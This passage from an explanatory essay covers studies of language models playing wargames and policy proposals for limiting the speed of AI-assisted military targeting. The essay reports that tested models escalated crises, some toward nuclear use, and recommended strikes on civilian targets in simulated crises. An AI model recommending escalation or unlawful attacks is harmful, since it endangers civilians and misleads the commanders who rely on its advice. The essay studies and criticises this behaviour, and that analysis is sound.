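League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the missing goals or the freer choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. They suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives, while the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training texts full of writing about coercion and nuclear strategy. Both could be right, since an instruction to win might lead a model to draw on those texts. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred games with one model would be enough to compare the explanations. They did not vary deadlines, so they did not repeat Payne's main comparison.

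They also found signs that models sometimes reproduce memorized history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne's Cold War setting might similarly have led models to repeat Cold War ideas. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, so the setting alone cannot have determined their moves. That is a good answer to the claim that the models were all following one script, but each may have learned a different script.

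### Making models less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter tested two simple ways to make a model escalate less. They repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate easily because it had less safety training than the models Rivera had tested. They scored each action, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

The researchers first lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choice is. Separately, they kept the temperature at 1.0 and changed the instructions. One version told the model to write private thoughts about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response. Another told it to write about ways to de-escalate.

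| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Thoughts about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Both sets of instructions let the model write up to 250 words, but the set about de-escalation reduced the score about twice as much as the other. What the model considered before acting therefore mattered, independently of how much it could write. Payne's models also wrote at length before each move and still escalated.

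The model still escalated to some extent in every version. The instruction to consider de-escalation eliminated nuclear actions, but these were already rare. The original version averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand could have received an excellent score. Officials want a model that avoids needless escalation without giving up what they are trying to protect, and we can't tell from this study whether the new instructions produced one.

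Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that users can partly control how aggressive a model is in a game. That control would also let a commander ask for tougher options.

### Models choosing targets

Escalation scores don't measure whether an attack is lawful. Drinkall tested legality separately by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 select actions in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. One measure counted strikes on civilian objects, which breach the principle of distinction. Another assigned each strike a simulated number of civilian casualties to measure how much harm a model would accept.

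All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. In this test, at least, an army using LLaMA instead of Gemini would have received nearly four times as many unlawful recommendations.

The average casualty value of the strikes rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. Restraint may have eroded during the crisis, or later targets may have been more valuable, which could make the greater harm proportionate. Drinkall did not vary the time available, so the increase does not show what faster decisions would do.

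Drinkall tested publicly available general-purpose models and does not claim to predict how specialised military versions would behave. An army could add legal checks or remove civilian objects from the list of possible targets. It could also have human officers play the same crises to see whether the models did any worse than the people they were meant to help.

### Real leaders and real systems

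Wargames are best at revealing possibilities that planners have overlooked. Wong cites Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list what has not occurred to them. In RAND's one-ship blockade, for example, nobody on the American side seems to have considered that an AI might send a signal they could not understand. Planners can prepare for that possibility without knowing how likely it is.

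Researchers cannot estimate the probability of war from wargames. League and Dawson point out that games push players towards action more than reality does. A president can let a week pass without a decision, but people who have given up a day to play a wargame usually expect something to happen. Players also differ in experience and mood, and few researchers have the resources to repeat a game often enough to average out those differences.

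Language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours. Repeating a game many times shows precisely how one model behaves, but not whether a human leader would do the same. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the data wargames generate are fundamentally human, because players bring their professional beliefs and attitudes to risk into the game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract contests between models offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from human exercises, then asks it to work on concrete problems such as a war over Taiwan in 2030.

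The contests are more useful as tests of the models themselves. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but officers may still ask them for advice. According to Keating, the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. If a model never lists concessions as an option, a general who is short of time may not consider them.

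How much the models' aggression matters depends on the general who receives their advice. The experts who played the Hoover game were less aggressive than the models, so they might reject the models' worst ideas. Keating's fellow players refused to let a machine fire without their order. Neither game shows what the same people would do with three minutes, a ranked list of attacks and no colleague to argue with. To find out, researchers would need to put people and models on the same team and run the same crisis at two speeds.

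## Proposals to limit the tempo of attack

No treaty in force sets a minimum time for deciding on an attack or a maximum number of attacks per day. Governments have instead negotiated over whether a person must exercise judgement or control, a requirement that a reviewer could claim to meet in twenty seconds or in two hours. A tempo limit would go further by setting a minimum time, a maximum rate or a compulsory pause for decisions to use force.

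### What governments have agreed

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks governments for their views. A successor resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. Neither resolution binds states or limits the speed of attacks.

The United States launched the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration asks states to test their systems and train staff to guard against automation bias. It also asks them to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, though this helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

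National and NATO policies also do not specify how long human review should take. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a 2023 American directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise human judgement. A commander who considers a one-minute review appropriate could claim to meet any of these standards.

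The closest proposal to a tempo limit comes from a group of experts (the GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, says that states should control the effects of lethal autonomous weapons, for example by restricting the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and "the number of engagements" a weapon can carry out on its own.

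A time limit and a limit on the number of attacks together cap the average rate of attack. A drone allowed 12 attacks in two hours can average no more than one every ten minutes, but it could carry out all 12 in the first minute. An army could also launch 100 such drones and make 1,200 attacks in the same two hours. To control tempo, the rule would need a minimum gap between attacks or a cap on attacks by the whole force.

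The draft also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people, so the draft's rules would not limit how fast an army could use them.

Even some weapons that steer themselves may fall outside the proposed limits. According to a UN transcript, the chair said at the group's last session that the text covers a weapon that chooses its own target from a class, but not one sent against a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular formation. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia seems to be the first kind, because it reportedly picked its own target at the petrol station. Russia could reply that the propane tanks at one chosen station were a specific group.

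### How the Geneva talks ended

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises a Washington Post investigation into how the text was weakened on the last day. American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, including requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that the human review requirement was deleted.

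The deletion of the duty to review each target matters most for tempo. The duty sets no minimum time for a review, but attacks can go only as fast as people can review targets, so an army that wants to attack faster has to find more reviewers or shorten the reviews. Without the duty, it can attack targets that no person has reviewed.

The remaining text is open to interpretation. Türkiye stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute but still considered the text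 a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

The next chance came at the CCW's review conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules, and halfway through the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

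In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for such a treaty, describes the final night of the talks. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft mandate was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Keaten (2026) reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* that the parties agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

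American policy may be loosening as well. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The 2023 directive contains safeguards similar to those deleted in Geneva. The government had not published the new version by late September.

### The Red Cross's guardrails

In an October 2026 interview for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the ICRC, said that targets are now "created at higher speed and higher frequency" and that this threatens human control. He wants to prohibit some kinds of autonomous weapon, restrict others, and set specific limits on decision-support systems that take people out of the sequence leading to an attack. He pointed out that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed and hurried, as soldiers often are.

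The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts included the second rule, but it was gone by July.

The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to targets whose status rarely changes deals with speed indirectly, by keeping these weapons away from the cases in which a skipped check does the most harm. A tank is still a military target an hour after somebody identifies it, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying shoppers by noon, so an attack on it needs a fresh check. The rule would not have protected the school in Minab, because that strike did not involve an autonomous weapon.

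### A minimum time for each review

The most direct tempo limit would forbid a strike until a trained person had spent a set time reviewing the target's file. Suppose the Israeli army had required 15 minutes, instead of the reported 20 seconds, for each of the 37,000 people Lavender marked. The reviews would have taken 9,250 hours, which 50 reviewers on duty around the clock could have completed in less than eight days. That would have been a short delay in a war that lasted far longer.

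The number of lives the rule would have saved is harder to estimate. In some units, reviewers reportedly checked only that the target was male, and a 15-minute review could have consisted of the same check as a 20-second one. In Holbrook's drone experiment, people had unlimited time and still deferred to a robot because they had nothing to check its opinion against. A useful rule would therefore also have to specify what the reviewer must check, such as a recent recording of the target's own voice.

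JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, two scientists at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, want systems designed to require human input "in specific steps of the targeting cycle". Woodcock and Dorsey's defence of friction supports a similar approach. People can complete a compulsory step without thinking, so a minimum time would be a natural addition.

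Witnesses in Congress raised the concern behind these proposals on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is a good reason to regulate the steps that come before a person approves an attack.

A reviewer could get around a minimum review time by opening ten files at once and letting the time pass without reading them. A headquarters could get around it by defining a group as a single target. If one file covers a "command network" of 50 men instead of one man, a 15-minute review leaves 18 seconds for each.

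### A cap on approvals per reviewer

A cap would limit how many strikes one person may approve in a shift. Medicine has a precedent. After American journalists exposed laboratories where hurried technicians were missing cervical cancers, Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to a limit of 100 slides per technician per day. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes each. The limit covers a technician's work at all laboratories, so no one can exceed it by working at two.

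Under a similar cap of 40 targets a day per reviewer, 20 people could have approved 800 of the roughly 1,000 targets that Maven reportedly suggested for the first day of the war on Iran in February 2026. Planners would probably have postponed strikes on fixed buildings of low urgency, including the supposed naval facility in Minab. The delay alone would not have corrected the file, but it might have saved many children by luck, because a day later the country would have known it was at war and many parents would have kept their children at home.

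A better argument for a cap is that it makes commanders set priorities. If a headquarters can approve only 800 targets and must drop 200, somebody has to decide which 200 matter least, and that person may ask whether they are worth striking at all. This is close to the habit of restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky fear losing.

The Geneva draft of December 2025 would cap attacks by machines but not approvals by people. A military cap on each person's approvals would also be easy to weaken, because an army could add approvers with less training, much as Israel let mid-ranking officers approve strikes in October 2023. The laboratory rule reduces this problem by requiring technicians to be qualified and setting lower limits for some based on their performance.

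### An expiry date for intelligence

Some mistakes come from outdated information, and a reviewer may not catch them even with plenty of time. An expiry rule would block a strike when the evidence is older than a set limit. The limit would depend on how quickly the facts change, perhaps one month for a building and one hour for a person.

A one-hour limit would have required another check before the Gaza strike that missed a money changer and killed two women, because officers had last confirmed his location seven hours earlier. Another check would have given the army a chance to find out that he had left, though it could still have been wrong, since a phone left on a table can suggest that its owner is at home.

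An expiry date would have marked the Minab file as out of date only if it ran from the day the images were taken. If each analyst's review of the same old images had restarted the clock, the file would have seemed current on the morning of the strike.

The treaty duty to verify targets already supports this idea. The United States could apply it without new technology or a new treaty by making target vetting, which is now optional, compulsory for old files.

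Armies could evade a limit on the age of target pictures by setting it too generously or by attaching a recent picture that shows nothing useful, such as one taken through cloud. Officers also need a way to act when no recent picture exists. If they can override the limit by clicking a box, they may treat it as they reportedly treated the warnings before the war on Iran. Requiring a named general to sign each exception and give a reason could at least discourage them from making exceptions.

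### Compulsory pauses and hotlines

A rule could require only a very short pause, forbidding another shot until someone had reassessed an unexpected result. Such a rule would have applied to the second bomb that NATO dropped at Grdelica in 1999. The pause would give attackers time to see whether the attack was unlawful, in which case they already have a duty to suspend it. A force could avoid the pause by firing all its weapons together, as the American military may have done at Minab.

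Longer pauses have a discouraging history. Members of the League of Nations promised in Article 12 of its Covenant to wait three months after a ruling by arbitrators or a court, or a report by the League's Council, before going to war over a dispute. In September 1935, arbitrators ruled on a border clash between Italy and Ethiopia, and Italy invaded Ethiopia a month later. The Council found that Italy had broken the article, but the sanctions that followed did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia.

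A mandatory pause before fighting would have given Serbia months instead of 48 hours to answer Austria-Hungary's ultimatum in July 1914. It might not have helped if armies could still mobilise during the pause, because the German generals feared their opponents' mobilisation. A pause therefore has to cover preparations too, and those are harder to define than fighting. Two armies using AI would face a similar difficulty, since each could use a one-hour ceasefire to prepare its next thousand targets.

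Unlike traders on a stock exchange, armies have to agree on their pauses, so they need a way to communicate. Advance notice works even better where it is possible. In March 1980, a Soviet missile exercise led American officers to convene a threat assessment conference. With advance notice, they would have known what they were probably seeing. Since 1988, an agreement between the two countries has required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including those from submarines.

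States could also give notice of large exercises with autonomous ships or drones, though a state could announce an exercise and then carry out an attack. Hotlines may fail because the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### More time for nuclear decisions

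In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the *Political Declaration* had contained a similar commitment, but the version that other states endorsed in November 2023 left it out.

Requiring human control would by itself have changed little in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because people were already in control. Their problem was a lack of time. If a president has only three to seven minutes to decide, a rule that he must decide in person does not give him any longer.

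Only changes to the weapons or the war plans can give leaders more time to decide. A government could promise not to launch until an enemy warhead had exploded, or store warheads apart from missiles so that a launch took hours. If every American nuclear weapon had needed six hours of preparation during the false alarm of June 1980, a president who believed the alarm could not have acted on it before officers discovered the fault. Since 2007, New Zealand, Switzerland and other states have sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions calling for nuclear weapons to be taken off high alert.

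Some measures are easy to reverse. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes and neither side could check the other's computers. Separating warheads from missiles takes longer to reverse and is easier to inspect. Its main danger is a race to reattach them. If one country needs six hours and its enemy needs 24, the faster one has an 18-hour advantage in a crisis, and the slower one has a reason to begin early. Russia was in the slower country's position in July 1914. Submarines that the enemy cannot find would make the race less dangerous.

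### Fixed limits on civilian harm

None of these rules would stop an army with enough staff and fresh intelligence from striking every lawful target on a long list. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore propose changing what is lawful. Their main reform of the proportionality rule has two versions, which Shereshevsky describes briefly. They also discuss building restraint into the software.

The first version would set a fixed threshold for civilian harm in strikes that use a decision-support system. The law would presume that a strike above the threshold was illegal unless the army showed otherwise. The second version would allow software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets.

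The two proposals would have had different effects in Gaza. A threshold of five expected civilian deaths, for example, would have made the strike on Shaldan al-Najjar, which also killed 20 of his relatives, presumptively illegal, given an honest estimate of who was in the house. The high-value rule might have allowed it because he was a senior commander. A strike on a low-ranking fighter at home with his wife and two children would fall below the threshold, with three expected civilian deaths, but the high-value rule would forbid it.

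A threshold for each strike also does not limit total deaths. All of the roughly 17,300 correct strikes in the earlier example would pass a limit of five, and about 34,700 bystanders a year would still die. If only 2 per cent of those targets were of high value, the second rule would allow about 350 strikes, with about 700 deaths. The second rule protects much better against large numbers of lawful targets, but it depends on how "high value" is defined, and an army under pressure could label many low-ranking fighters as high value.

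Shereshevsky concedes that the reform would succeed only if it did not encourage the defending side to put more of its fighters and equipment among civilians. A commander who lives next to three civilians could be attacked under a limit of five. If he moved into a building with ten, he would be protected by the presumption, and his presence would endanger them. The present law already creates some of this incentive, but it is too vague for him to be sure how many civilians he needs near him. He could be sure if the limit were published. Keeping it secret would avoid that problem, but then nobody outside the attacking army could tell whether the army was keeping to the limit.

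If the limit applies only to strikes that used software, the attacker also has an incentive to evade it, either by having an analyst retype the recommendation or by going back to older methods that may be less accurate. Applying the limit to every strike would close this gap but require a much larger change in the law, which governments that resisted the Geneva draft would be unlikely to accept.

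### Military disadvantage and self-defence

Armies object that a slower force may lose. Suppose a Russian howitzer stays in place for eight minutes after firing. A compulsory ten-minute review would let it escape, and it could then shell a town. Even a short review would take too long when a missile is one minute from a ship. Any workable tempo limit needs an exception for responding to attacks already under way.

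Exceptions to limits on attacks tend to grow. In November 2021 the New York Times reported on an American special operations unit in Syria that could avoid the usual checks by calling a strike self-defence. By late 2018, according to an Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes, the unit was claiming self-defence in about 80 per cent of them. Its partners on the ground may have been in constant danger, but a rule with this exception can depend heavily on how the attacker labels a strike.

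An exception based on facts that a computer records would be harder to stretch. It could apply to a launcher that has fired within the past half hour, a moving vehicle that drone footage shows is armed, or a missile in flight. A building that has stood for ten years would not qualify unless someone was shooting from it. The army would lose little by waiting to strike targets that do not qualify, and most of the induced time pressure comes from them.

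An army that slowed its attacks would still lose some surprise, even against fixed targets. If only one side obeys the limit, only that side has this disadvantage. Governments accept similar disadvantages whenever they ban a useful weapon, but they usually want to know that their enemies have banned it too.

### Whether anyone could check

Most evidence of whether an attacker was complying with tempo limits would be on its own computers, alongside some of its most valuable secrets. Foreign analysts can roughly estimate strikes per day by counting craters in satellite images, but the images don't show how long anyone spent on a decision or how many people shared the work.

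In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution for autonomous weapons that could also work for reviews. For every attack, the army would keep a sealed record of who decided, when, and on what evidence. It would immediately give an outside body a "hash" of the record, a short string of characters calculated from the record that changes if anyone alters it. The record itself would stay secret. If investigators later asked about a strike, the army would open that record to them, and they could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had rewritten it.

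Inspectors could check compliance with a minimum review time by examining a random sample of records. If all the records in a sample of 59 met the minimum, inspectors could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of all the records broke the rule. An army could let a neutral judge or its own parliament inspect the sample after a war, when most of the secrets had lost their value.

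The hash proves that the record is unchanged, but not that the reviewer was paying attention or that the army recorded every strike. Inspectors could compare the number of records with the number of craters, but a belligerent could blame some of the craters on others. The method also works only if a government is willing to open any of its records, which the unpublished Minab report puts in doubt.

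Domestic rules would avoid part of this problem. A parliament can order its army to keep such records, and an inspector general with the right clearance can read them without showing them to an enemy. This could protect civilians, though it would not reassure the enemy.

### Faster legal checks

An army could speed up legal review instead of slowing attacks to match it. Within seconds, software can compare a target's coordinates with maps of schools and hospitals, check the target against the no-strike list, and determine how old the latest picture is. Gault mentions the possibility of writing humanitarian law into AI, though Gisel wants new rules as well. Russia made a related argument against new restrictions at the September meeting, saying that autonomous weapons can already reduce harm.

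The approach suits questions of fact much better than judgments about whether expected deaths are excessive. Zhou and Greipl pointed out that nobody can state such a judgment as a mathematical goal. A sensible system would check the facts and send doubtful cases to a person with time to think.

In an example with invented figures, 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are unlawful. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the unlawful targets if they have 30 minutes per file, and 30 per cent if they have five minutes. An automatic check flags 18 of the 20 but wrongly flags 49 lawful targets.

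| Method | Hours of review | Unlawful targets approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five minutes on every file | 83 | 14 |
| 30 minutes on every file | 500 | 4 |
| Automatic check, then 30 minutes on each flagged file only | 34 | 5.6 |
| The same, plus five minutes on each of the other files | 111 | 5 |

The automatic check comes close to the result of a full review in less than a tenth of the time, which is a strong argument against slowing everything equally. But the last row may be too optimistic, because a reviewer who sees a green light has little reason to look for the two mistakes the computer missed, which are also likely to be the hardest to find.

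A flag must also stop the strike, or commanders can dismiss it. If the software had blocked the Minab file until someone attached a recent picture, officers would have had to find one or order someone to break the rule.

The army may use the hours saved to process more targets. If it uses the third method on 10,000 targets instead of 1,000, its reviewers will work about 335 hours, still less than a full review of the original list would take. At the same error rates, they will approve 56 unlawful targets instead of the four that slow review would have let through. An army that speeds up its legal checks can keep the number of unlawful approvals down only if it also limits how many targets it strikes.
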